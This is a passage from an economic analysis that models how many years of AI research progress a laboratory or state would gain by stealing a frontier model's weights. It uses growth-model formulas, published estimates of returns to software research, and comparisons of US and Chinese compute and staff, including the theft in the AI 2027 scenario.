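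Headcounts leave out the research that AI already does. If the thief's AI research labour was growing faster than its staff before the theft, then n, the growth rate of its total research labour, was higher than its headcount growth, and the theft gains it less time. A thief that had little prospect of expanding its research labour on its own would gain more time.

The same formula gives the step ratio, m, that a thief would need to wipe out a rival's lead, as Ro Khanna warned that China could do. If the victim is L years ahead on the same growth path and stays on it, the thief eventually catches up only if m is greater than e^(nL). With n at 0.86, m must be above 2.4 to close a lead of one year, 5.6 for two years and 13 for three.

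Catching up also takes time. With a step ratio of 5, the thief needs about 1.3 years to close a one-year lead and would never quite close a two-year lead. A shorter lead is much easier to close. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models trail the best closed models by four months. If the thief were that far behind, a step ratio of only 1.33 would be enough to catch up in the long run, and a step ratio of 5 would close the gap in a little under four months.

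The victim is unlikely to stay on its old path, though, since it has the same model and may have more chips. If it put the model to work at the same time and with the same step ratio, its progress would speed up just as much, and the ratio between the two technology levels would not change. The thief would still be ahead of where it would have been without the theft.

### A research force that does not grow

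The long-run formula for the time gained breaks down when n is zero, because there is no longer a hiring curve to move along. Suppose that export controls and a lack of money would have frozen the thief's research force at 1,000 from the day of the theft, and that with the stolen model it stays at 5,000 instead. The running total of research then rises in a straight line. If g0 is the growth rate just before the theft, we get:

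without the theft: A(t)^β = A(0)^β (1 + βg0t)

with the theft: A(t)^β = A(0)^β (1 + βMg0t)

growth after the theft = Mg0/(1 + βMg0t)

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) derives a similar path for a shrinking population of researchers. His solution approaches this one as the rate of decline goes to zero.

The thief again starts at M times its old growth rate, but now growth keeps falling towards zero. It passes the old rate, g0, on the way down after this long:

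time to return to the old growth rate = (1 − 1/M)/(βg0)

The thief returns to its old rate of progress in less than 1/(βg0) years, however large the theft. If λ and β are 0.5 and g0 is 0.86, this limit is 2.3 years, and with a step ratio of 5 the return takes 1.3 years. By then A has risen fivefold, and research has become harder by M, the same factor by which the theft raised the flow of ideas.

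The theft is still helping when the thief's growth returns to its old rate, because without the theft growth would have fallen to about 0.55 by then. The next table covers a thief with a step ratio of 5 and a research force that stays constant with or without the theft.

| Years after the theft | Growth with the theft | Growth without it | A relative to the no-theft path | Time gained (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
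| 0 | 1.92 | 0.86 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.71 | 1.49 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.88 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 2.47 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 3.40 | 6.2 |

The relative level still approaches m^(λ/β), or five here, but much more slowly than when the research force grows. After five years it is 3.4, compared with 4.4 for the thief whose research force grows at 0.86. A constant research force adds less new research each year relative to what it has already done, so the work from before the theft takes longer to become unimportant.

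The time gained, by contrast, never stops rising. The thief follows the same path as before the theft but M times as fast, so each year it makes progress that would otherwise have taken 2.24 years. After ten years it is 12.4 years ahead of its old schedule. Progress on that schedule would have been very slow, however, so those 12.4 years amount to only a modest improvement in the software.

If the research force shrinks, the theft never produces its full level effect. In Jones's solution for that case, A levels off towards a fixed maximum because the number of researchers falls too fast to keep raising it. Suppose the thief's labour falls at 0.5 log points a year, halving about every 17 months as chips fail and staff leave. With the other values unchanged, A would eventually reach 7.4 times its starting level without the theft and 23 times with it. The theft would leave the thief's final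 technology level about 3.2 times as high as it would otherwise have been, instead of five times.

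## How the fishing-out parameter sets the size and length of the burst

The example so far has used a fishing-out parameter, β, of 0.5. A higher β means that progress in AI software gets harder faster, which makes the thief's burst of progress smaller. It may also make the burst shorter, depending on whether we hold fixed the growth of the thief's research labour or the growth of its software as we raise β.

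### Raising β in the example

For the thief with a step ratio of 5, a λ of 0.5 and research labour growing at 0.86 a year, doubling β from 0.5 to 1 halves the ordinary growth rate, λn/β, from 0.86 to 0.43. The theft still multiplies growth by 2.24 on the first day, and the excess still halves after 0.86 years, because that time depends only on M and λn. The thief also still gains 1.9 years in the long run, but the lasting gain in its technology level, m^(λ/β), shrinks from a factor of 5 to a factor of 2.24.

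The timing stays the same because doubling β in this way is equivalent to changing the units of A. Suppose a laboratory starts reporting the square root of its software's efficiency. A hundredfold improvement now counts as tenfold, so the reported growth rate halves, and rewriting the idea production function in the new units doubles β. The laboratory's research hasn't changed, so it reaches every milestone on the same date. Because the technology level has no natural units, as Tadepalli points out, a value of β means little until we say what A measures.

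Now suppose we know the thief's software was improving at 0.86 a year before the theft, and we learn that β is 1 instead of 0.5. To keep up that pace on harder problems, the thief must have been expanding its research labour at 1.72 a year, or 5.6-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. On the balanced growth path λn equals βg*, so a higher β with the same g* makes the excess growth fade faster, and it halves after 0.43 years. The theft gains the thief only 0.94 years, because at that rate of expansion its research labour would have grown fivefold in that time anyway.

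The table extends both comparisons to other values of β, with λ at 0.5 and a step ratio of 5.

| β | Long-run gain in A | Excess halves after (n fixed at 0.86) | Time gained (n fixed at 0.86) | Excess halves after (growth fixed at 0.86) | Time gained (growth fixed at 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 0.86 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.86 years | 1.9 years | 0.86 years | 1.9 years |
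| 1 | 2.24 | 0.86 years | 1.9 years | 0.43 years | 0.94 years |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.86 years | 1.9 years | 0.21 years | 0.47 years |

If the thief's research force is constant, there is no hiring rate to adjust, and a higher β always shortens the burst for a given starting growth rate. Growth falls back to its old rate after 0.64 years when β is 1 and after 1.3 years when β is 0.5.

For a real laboratory, we might be able to measure how fast its staff and chips grow and how fast its software improves. λn/β must then equal the observed software growth, so we can't raise β without raising λ in proportion.

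### Estimates for the whole economy

The best-known estimates of β come from the 2020 study by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. On a balanced growth path, β equals λ times the growth of research effort, divided by the growth of technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could speed up technological progress, reports that this formula gives a β of 3.1 for the aggregate economy between 1930 and 2015, with λ at 1 and research effort growing by 4.3 percent a year. This is in line with Jones's figure of about 3.

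If λ is 0.75, β is only 2.4, because some of the decline in what each researcher achieves then comes from more people working at once rather than from ideas getting harder to find. Even at 2.4, a team of constant size would need about five times as long for each doubling of productivity as for the one before.

The two pairs of values have almost the same ratio of λ to β, 0.32 and 0.31, so they imply almost the same long-run gain from a fivefold step in research labour, about 1.7-fold. But the bursts differ. If research labour normally grows at 4 percent a year, productivity growth jumps fivefold when λ is 1, and half of the excess is gone in 4.6 years. When λ is 0.75, productivity growth jumps 3.3-fold and the excess takes 8.7 years to halve. Both pairs fit the historical growth rates about equally well.

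*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75 for the exponent on research labour and 2.4 for the fishing-out parameter. If the number of researchers grows 4 percent a year, these values give productivity growth of 1.25 percent a year. The next table applies the same step ratio of 5 to the thief and to an economy with these values.

| | The thief's AI software | The whole economy |
|---|---|---|
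| λ | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| β | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Research labour growth, n | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Growth before the step | 0.86 | 0.0125 |
| Growth just after the step | 1.92 | 0.042 |
| Excess growth halves after | 0.86 years | 8.7 years |
| Long-run gain in A | 5 | 1.65 |
| Time gained in the long run | 1.9 years | 40 years |

The economy's gain is small because its β is much larger than its λ. Its burst is long mainly because its research force grows slowly. If the thief had the economy's λ and β but its own research labour still grew at 0.86, its gain would also fall to 1.65, but half of the excess growth would be gone in about five months. The 40 years gained amount to only a 65 percent improvement in technology, because progress is 1.25 percent a year.

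*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also works through a larger case, in which a century of technological progress happens in a decade. Multiplying the number of researchers by 21.5 would make progress ten times as fast on the first day, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. To sustain that pace, the number of researchers would then have to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4 percent. If it kept growing at 4 percent, as in the simple model of the theft, half of the extra speed would be gone in a little over three years.

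### Estimates for AI software

For software, researchers usually estimate the ratio of λ to β directly. They call it the returns to software research, r, and define it as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is the total research done so far, so 200 people working for one year add as much as 100 working for two. When A measures efficiency, r equals λ/β, and the thief's long-run gain is m^r. If the step ratio m is 5, the gain is fivefold when r is 1 and 25-fold when r is 2.

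Tadepalli calculates a value for r and compares it with earlier estimates. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for computer chess in 2024. Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates for language models and computer vision in 2025. Forethought started from an estimate for computer vision and adjusted it for future AI research. In an earlier Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated only a range, by comparing how fast efficiency doubled in several areas of software with how fast research input grew. Cunningham and colleagues separately get an r of about 1, because they estimate that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both triple each year.

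The last column of the table works out the long-run gain for the thief with a step ratio of 5.

| Estimate | Area of research | r | Range of r | Long-run gain in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 3.8 (2.3–6.1) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | about 1 | none given | 5 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 5.6 (2.1–58) |
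| Forethought | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.9 (1.9–330) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 7.6 (3.2–29) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 21 (5.6–175) |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 | 5–625 |

These gains assume that better software doesn't add to the AI workforce. If it did, an r above 1 could make progress keep accelerating. The central estimates look fairly close together, but they imply gains from about 4-fold to 21-fold, and the ranges are far wider. The time gained is 1.9 years in every row if the thief's research labour grows at 0.86. We can therefore be much more confident about how many years the theft saves than about how much it improves the software.

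Each estimate depends on how efficiency is measured. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of yearly progress that range from 1.5-fold, for pretraining small models, to 10-fold, for the whole process of building a model. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data.) If research effort triples every year, r would be 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end, and the thief's long-run gain would be 1.8 or 29, respectively.

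Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four measures of efficiency. Half the weight goes to the fall in the computing power needed to run a model that reaches a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Researchers inferred a 3.2-fold improvement each year from the prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half of the weight goes to two measures of pretraining and one of image recognition. The average is 0.92 log points a year, and dividing it by staff growth of 0.86 gives the r of 1.07.

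One pretraining measure is much lower than the others. It comes from a study that retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold didn't depend on the scale of training. That part alone would imply an r of only about 0.1 and a gain of 1.2 for the thief. Methods that pay off only in very large training runs would do little for a thief without enough chips for such runs, so the other measures may be too optimistic in that case.

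The choice of research input matters just as much. Tadepalli counts staff, but mentions an alternative from Ho and Whitfill that also counts chips used for experiments and gives them about two thirds of the weight. Research input then grows at 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, which lowers r to 0.8. The thief's gain falls much more than the lower r alone would imply, because the theft adds only labour. Labour has a third of the weight, so multiplying it by five raises total research input only 1.7-fold. The long-run gain is then about 1.5-fold, and the theft saves the thief about half a year.

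The mismatch in time periods is another weakness. Tadepalli notes that the staff figures mostly cover the years since late 2022, whereas the open-model prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. If research labour grew at a different rate in those 19 months, the ratio is wrong.

A single value of r can depend on a lot of judgement, as Forethought's estimate shows. Forethought starts with Epoch AI's figure for computer vision, about 1.4. It doubles this because more efficient training also makes it possible to train more capable models, then adds 45 percent for techniques that improve a model after pretraining, which brings r to about 4.

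Forethought then lowers r to 3 because it assumes that the number of chips for experiments stops increasing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer find easy improvements on ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because it expects returns to worsen as software approaches its limits. The thief's long-run gain would be 9.5 with the value of r at the start of this calculation, about 600 with the value in the middle, and 6.9 with the final value. The first and last gains are close only because large adjustments to r in opposite directions nearly cancel out.

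Some of these adjustments do not fully apply to the thief. If the thief kept buying chips, the estimate would not need the full reduction for a fixed chip supply. Forethought counts any software improvement as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Its 6.9-fold gain therefore measures useful AI labour and is not directly comparable with a gain in training efficiency.

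### Why the ratio is not enough

If better data showed that r is exactly 1, we would know that the thief in the example ends up with five times the technology level it would otherwise have had and gains 1.9 years. We still wouldn't know how high its growth would jump or how long the burst would last, because both also depend on λ itself.

The problem is that steady growth provides one equation for two unknowns:

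λ/β = g/n

If both parameters are high, extra researchers speed up progress a lot at first, but the difficulty also rises quickly. Both effects are weaker if the parameters are low. The two cases look identical in a laboratory whose research force grows at a constant rate, but very different after a theft, as the table shows for r = 1, a step ratio of 5 and research labour growing at 0.86.

| λ and β | Growth just after the theft | Excess growth halves after | A relative to the no-theft path after one year | In the long run |
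|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 2.4 years | 1.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 0.86 years | 2.1 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 2.88 | 0.41 years | 2.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 4.30 | 0.21 years | 3.3 | 5 |

This would matter to a thief in a race. With λ and β at 1, the thief would be 1.4 years ahead of its old schedule after the first year. With both at 0.25, it would be about five months ahead, and most of the 1.9-year gain would still be to come.

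To estimate λ and β separately, we would need a laboratory whose research labour changed suddenly. We could calculate λ from the immediate change in growth and β from how quickly that change then faded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the steady historical pace of algorithmic progress a reasonable basis for estimating their ratio, and list measuring the return to research away from the balanced path as future work. A theft would make such a measurement possible. For example, if we knew that the thief's research labour had risen fivefold and its growth 2.24-fold, λ would be 0.5.

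Forethought deals with the problem by sampling r separately from a second parameter, which measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel while the chips for experiments stay the same. It then sets β to make the two consistent. The second parameter ranges from 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3, so five times the labour would at first make progress 1.3 to 2.6 times as fast. The median combines a λ of 0.6 with the assumption that labour accounts for half of software progress. Forethought says it knows of no good evidence on λ.

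The evidence from the wider economy is also thin. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes a λ of 0.75, following Bloom and his colleagues. The paper cites work by Jones and John Williams that suggests λ is above 0.5. It also cites a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent duplication is really a fall in researchers' average ability as their number grows, because the most able people go into research first.

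Copies of a stolen model would all be equally able, which is a reason to expect λ to be closer to 1, unless they duplicate each other's work more than people do.

λ may not stay constant when labour rises sharply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an alternative, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which a growing workforce first takes on the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel, so each further increase in labour helps less than the last. If λ starts at 0.75, a fivefold rise in labour makes progress 2.2 times as fast in this version, compared with 3.3 times if λ stays constant. The thief's growth just after the theft would then be about 1.9 instead of 2.9.

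## How the thief's existing research base changes the gain

The thief in the example had 1,000 researchers before the theft. If a laboratory with 200 researchers stole the same model, or one with 10,000, the step ratio would be very different. With R for the thief's effective research labour just before the theft and S for the labour that the stolen model adds:

m = (R + S)/R = 1 + S/R

Suppose that S is 4,000 for every thief and that research labour normally grows at a rate n of 0.86 a year. The step ratio m is then 21 for a thief with 200 researchers, 5 for one with 1,000 and 1.4 for one with 10,000. The time gained, ln(m)/n, is about 3.5, 1.9 and 0.4 years respectively, so the thief with the fewest researchers gains the most.

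The absolute gains are much more even than the proportional ones. On a balanced growth path, A is proportional to R^(λ/β), so if λ equals β, 4,000 extra researchers eventually add the same amount to every thief's technology level. The small thief's level rises 21-fold only because it started so low. If λ/β is 1.26, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision, the largest thief's absolute gain is about 60 percent bigger than the smallest thief's. If λ/β is 0.83, their colleagues' estimate for computer chess, the smallest thief's gain is about 40 percent bigger.

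A thief in a race cares most about how far behind it still is. Suppose the victim has 20,000 effective researchers, including copies of its own model, and all laboratories are on balanced growth paths with the same parameters. The table shows how far behind the victim each thief ends up in the long run.

| Thief's own researchers | Step ratio | Time gained | Behind the victim without the theft | Behind the victim with the theft |
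|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21 | 3.5 years | 5.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.9 years | 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |

The smallest thief saves the most time and still finishes last. Adding 4,000 researchers to each laboratory can't change their order.

A real laboratory with 200 researchers would probably start less than 5.4 years behind, because it can copy other people's work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release.

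### What a small thief can use

The comparison gives every thief the same S, but S depends on the number of chips. In the example, 20,000 chips provide the equivalent of 4,000 researchers. The small thief has 100 chips per existing researcher, the medium thief 20 and the large thief only 2. If all three had 20 chips per existing researcher, S would be 800, 4,000 and 40,000 respectively. Each thief would then have a step ratio of 5 and gain 1.9 years.

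*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" relative to the company that runs it. With 5 percent of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A thief with as many researchers but a tenth of the victim's computing power would need half of its own to run that many agents, so the same model could count as a superhuman coder at the victim's laboratory but not at the thief's.

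The thief's own staff also limit the gain. If the model can do half of the tasks, they limit m to about 5.9 in Tadepalli's formula, however many copies the thief runs. The thief with 200 researchers could get close to that limit, but it would need a model that could do at least 95 percent of the tasks to raise m to 21.

The next table shows the step ratio under each assumption. "Same chips" means that every thief has 20,000 chips. The last two columns use Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

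| Thief's own researchers | Same chips, AI does every task | 20 chips per researcher, AI does every task | Same chips, AI does half of the tasks | Same chips, AI does a quarter of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21 | 5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the model can do a quarter of the tasks, the small laboratory gains 0.8 years from the theft and the medium one 0.7, so the small laboratory's advantage shrinks to about a month. In absolute terms, larger laboratories gain more. If the model can do half of the tasks, the theft adds the equivalent of about 750 researchers to the smallest laboratory, 2,400 to the medium one and the full 4,000 to the largest. Only the largest has enough people to keep up with all the work the copies produce.

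### A thief that already has a good model

Most laboratories that could run a stolen frontier model already use AI systems for some of their research. The stolen copies would replace those systems on the same chips, so the theft would add only the difference in research labour between the two.

Suppose the medium thief already gets the equivalent of 3,000 researchers from its own model. Switching its chips to the stolen model raises this to 4,000, so its total research labour, including its human researchers, rises from 4,000 to 5,000. The step ratio is 1.25 and the thief gains about three months, compared with 1.9 years if it had no model of its own.

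The thief might not even need to build a model to be in this position, because it could download an open one. The best open models lag the frontier by four months, a gap only about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Banerjee doubts that other states would pay much for stolen frontier weights if open models are only a couple of months behind.

But public indexes compare released models, while Banerjee's argument about theft concerns an unreleased one. If that model is much better at research than any released model, the thief could gain far more than the four-month lag suggests.

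### A thief that grows slowly

A thief whose research labour grows more slowly saves more time from the same step ratio. If research labour at the largest laboratory grew at 0.1 a year instead of 0.86, a step ratio of 1.4 would still improve its software only 1.4-fold, but it would save the laboratory 3.4 years. The smallest thief needs a step ratio of 21 to save slightly more time than that.

Whatever slows the thief's growth may also limit how many copies of the stolen model it can run. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced American computing power from overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person with knowledge of the Chinese developer Moonshot, who says the company expects the time between major releases to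 increase from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to this computing power.

Suppose restrictions like these halved both the medium thief's chips and its growth rate. The stolen model would add the equivalent of only 2,000 researchers, so the step ratio would fall from 5 to 3. The thief would gain 2.6 years instead of 1.9, but the long-run gain in its software would be threefold instead of fivefold. It would also lose ground to any rival that kept growing at the old rate.

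### How far apart the real developers are

The best estimates of computing power cover only American companies. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts each company's mix of AI chips into the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. The figures include computing power used for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025.

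| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's computing power. That implies a national total of about 2 million, not much more than OpenAI alone had. This total is very uncertain because the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

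Individual Chinese companies are much further behind. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimates the American advantage at ten to a hundred times, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The November rule may widen the gap further. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that the new restrictions have largely cut Chinese laboratories off from newer, more powerful chips.

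Good figures for research staff are even scarcer. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, estimates that the leading American company had about 1,000 employees in 2024 and the leading Chinese one about 200. These figures are rough inputs to a forecast of how many people know each company's technical secrets, and they are now two years old. Dean expected the American team to about double by the end of 2026, to 2,000, and the Chinese team to grow about fivefold, to 1,000.

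Headcounts also don't measure differences in ability. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and thinks the American laboratories probably have the best talent.

A smaller thief may not get the larger step ratio, because the ratio depends on chips per researcher. With a tenth of the victim's chips and a fifth of its staff, the thief has half as many chips per researcher as the victim. A model that multiplies the victim's research labour by 5 would multiply the thief's by 3. If the thief instead had half the victim's staff and still a tenth of its chips, its step ratio would be only 1.8. The extra people would still increase the thief's total research labour, but each of them would have fewer copies of the model to work with.

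China trails the US by much less in AI capabilities than in chips. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the lag could now reach nine months because of export controls and American companies' efforts to stop distillation.

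### Closing a seven-month gap

Whether the theft lets a thief who is seven months behind catch up depends mostly on how the victim uses the same model. Suppose neither laboratory uses the model at first and both expand their research labour at a rate of 0.86 a year. If they are on the same growth path, a seven-month lead means the victim has about 1.65 times as much research labour, or 1,650 researchers when the thief has 1,000.

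As before, a jump in research labour doesn't change how fast research labour grows afterwards, so the laboratory with more research labour ends up ahead. The table shows the outcome in six cases. In each case, the thief runs the model on 20,000 chips, which provide the equivalent of 4,000 researchers.

| Who uses the model | Thief's research labour | Victim's research labour | Long-run position of the thief |
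|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,650 | 7 months behind |
| Only the thief | 5,000 | 1,650 | 15 months ahead |
| Both, and the victim has 1.65 times as many chips | 5,000 | 8,250 | 7 months behind |
| Both, and the victim has 10 times as many chips | 5,000 | 41,650 | 2.5 years behind |
| Both, with 10 times as many chips, but the AI can do only half of the tasks | 3,400 | 8,100 | 1 year behind |
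| Only the victim, with 10 times as many chips | 1,000 | 41,650 | 4.3 years behind |

If only the thief uses the model for research, it catches up with the victim after about seven months and then pulls ahead. Banerjee has this leapfrogging in mind, but it requires that the victim not use its own best research tool, and in Banerjee's example the victim is already using the model.

When both laboratories use the AI model, the thief narrows its original gap only if it has more chips per researcher than the victim. To catch up, it needs as much total research labour as the victim. The thief in the table has 650 fewer people, so its copies would need to do the work of 650 more researchers than the victim's copies do. A thief with fewer people and fewer chips can't overtake the victim in this version of the growth model.

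If the thief has a tenth of the victim's chips, it falls further behind than it was before either laboratory had the model. The theft is still very valuable, because without it the thief would end up 4.3 years behind instead of 2.5.

The thief does better if the AI can do only half of the tasks, because the victim also runs short of people and its extra chips add little. The long-run gap is then about a year, or only eight months if the AI can do a quarter of the tasks. The shortage of people also keeps a small thief from getting a huge step ratio.

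The gaps in the table take years to develop fully. Epoch AI points out that a laboratory that copies a rival's innovations also falls behind during the months it needs for a new training run.

The thief's position would be worse if the victim also grew faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the victim's research labour quadrupled every year and the thief's only tripled, a theft that multiplied the thief's research labour by five would delay the widening of the gap by less than six years. OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 10 in 2027.

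### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast published in April 2025, gives numerical estimates for a theft of this kind. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the forecast on trend extrapolations, expert feedback and about 25 tabletop exercises, and they regard the part after 2026, which includes the theft, as much less certain than the earlier part.

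In the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. The government starts to merge the country's AI companies into one research effort, which soon controls almost half of China's AI chips. A state-backed thief could therefore run far more copies of a stolen model than any single Chinese company could.

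The figure for China's share still looks reasonably accurate. *Compute Forecast*, a separate projection, calls a share of 11 percent in 2026 plausible because it is close to Epoch AI's recent estimate of 11.5 percent. But that estimate measures the chips' power consumption, so it would overstate China's share of computing if China's older chips do less work per watt.

The summary of AI 2027 puts 10 percent of the world's AI computing power at the central Chinese site, similar to the share of a single top American laboratory. The full scenario implies a smaller share. It places 40 percent of China's chips at the site in February 2027, which would be about 5 percent of the world total if China still had 12 percent.

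The scenario measures research speed with a "progress multiplier", the number of times faster a company's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. OpenBrain's first research model, Agent-1, raises the multiplier to 1.5 in early 2026, and stealing it would speed up China's research by nearly 50 percent. Later versions of Agent-1 raise OpenBrain's multiplier to 2, and Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027. China steals Agent-2 in February.

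The multiplier describes the speed of progress, so it corresponds to M in the growth model, not the step ratio, m. If λ is 0.5, making research 1.5 times as fast takes 2.25 times as much research labour, and making it three times as fast takes nine times as much. With research labour growing at 0.86 a year, a thief with no AI help before the theft would gain about 0.9 years from Agent-1 and 2.6 years from Agent-2. If the thief's own models already made its research 1.5 times as fast, Agent-2 would only double its speed, and the gain would be 1.6 years.

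These gains help explain the choice China's leaders face in *AI 2027* between stealing a model now and waiting for Agent-2. They may get only one chance, because they expect OpenBrain to notice a theft and tighten its security. Agent-2 would give them a much larger boost, but OpenBrain might make its weights too hard to steal while they wait.

A gain of 1.6 years may not be enough to close a six-month gap, because OpenBrain was already using Agent-2 when China stole it. With the same model and no more chips per researcher, DeepCent could at best match OpenBrain's multiplier. DeepCent also has to get Agent-2 running efficiently before the model can speed up its research. In March, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, runs 200,000 copies of it and raises its multiplier to 4.

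Dean nevertheless expects the theft to narrow the American lead significantly, partly because China obtains a frontier model at once instead of having to develop one. The growth model leaves out that immediate benefit.

A later theft could bring a much larger gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a superhuman coder a multiplier of 5, an AI that outperforms the best human researchers a multiplier of 25, and one that vastly outperforms them a multiplier of 250. They caution that these figures depend heavily on intuitive judgement, and they have since replaced the model behind the figures. The multipliers apply to the leading developer with its own staff and chips, so a thief with fewer chips per researcher would gain less.

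In the scenario, Russia also tries and fails to steal Agent-2. Its spies regularly take algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has little use for them because it has no notable AI project of its own. The simple formula, 1 + S/R, overstates the gain for a country with almost no AI researchers. It gives an enormous step ratio, but such a country would lack the chips to run many copies and the people to do the work the model can't.

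## What happens if the stolen workforce does not keep pace

The fivefold gain in the example lasts only if the thief keeps expanding the stolen workforce as fast as its own workforce. If it can't, or if it would soon have had an equally good model anyway, it still gets a burst of progress, but its lead over where it would have been without the theft eventually disappears.

### A fixed number of copies

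Suppose the thief can't get any more chips for the stolen model. The copies keep doing the work of 4,000 researchers while the thief's own research force grows at 0.86 a year. Total research labour is 5 times its no-theft value at first, 2.7 times after one year, 1.7 times after two and 1.05 times after five.

The result is easiest to derive when λ is 1, because the staff and the copies then make separate contributions that we can add up. If R is the thief's own research labour on the day of the theft and S is the labour that the copies supply:

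A(t)^β = A(0)^β [e^(nt) + (S/R)nt]

The exponential term is the no-theft path, and the other term is what the copies have added. Dividing by the no-theft path gives the thief's lead:

(A with the theft / A without it)^β = 1 + (S/R) nt e^(−nt)

The copies add the same amount to A^β every year, but A^β would grow exponentially even without the theft, so the addition matters less and less. The proportional lead peaks after 1/n years and then shrinks towards zero. With S/R at 4 and n at 0.86, the ratio of A^β with the theft to A^β without it peaks at about 2.5 after 1.2 years, then falls to 1.2 after five years and 1.01 after ten. If β is 1, this is also the ratio of the technology levels.

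With λ and β at 0.5, as in the main example, we have to calculate the lead numerically. Duplicated work makes the copies less productive at first, so the lead peaks lower and later, at 1.85 after 1.8 years. It also fades more slowly. After five years, the thief's technology level is still 1.36 times its no-theft value.

Once the lead starts to shrink, the thief's software improves more slowly than it would have without the theft. After three years it grows at about 0.75 a year instead of 0.86. The thief has already found many of the easier ideas, and its remaining advantage in labour no longer makes up for the difficulty of finding new ones. Its software is still better at every date than it would have been without the theft.

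When λ is 1, the height of the peak depends only on S/R, and its timing depends only on n. A thief with 200 researchers of its own would reach a peak of 8.4, and one with 10,000 would reach 1.15, both after 1.2 years. A thief with 1,000 researchers whose own labour grew at 0.1 a year would still reach 2.5, but after ten years. A fixed set of copies therefore stays valuable for much longer to a laboratory whose own labour grows slowly.

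Buying some chips helps only temporarily. If the stolen workforce grows at 0.43 a year, half as fast as the thief's own, the lead peaks at 3 after 1.6 years, rather than at 2.5 after 1.2 years. It still eventually disappears, as it does whenever the stolen workforce grows more slowly than the thief's own.

### A model the thief would have had anyway

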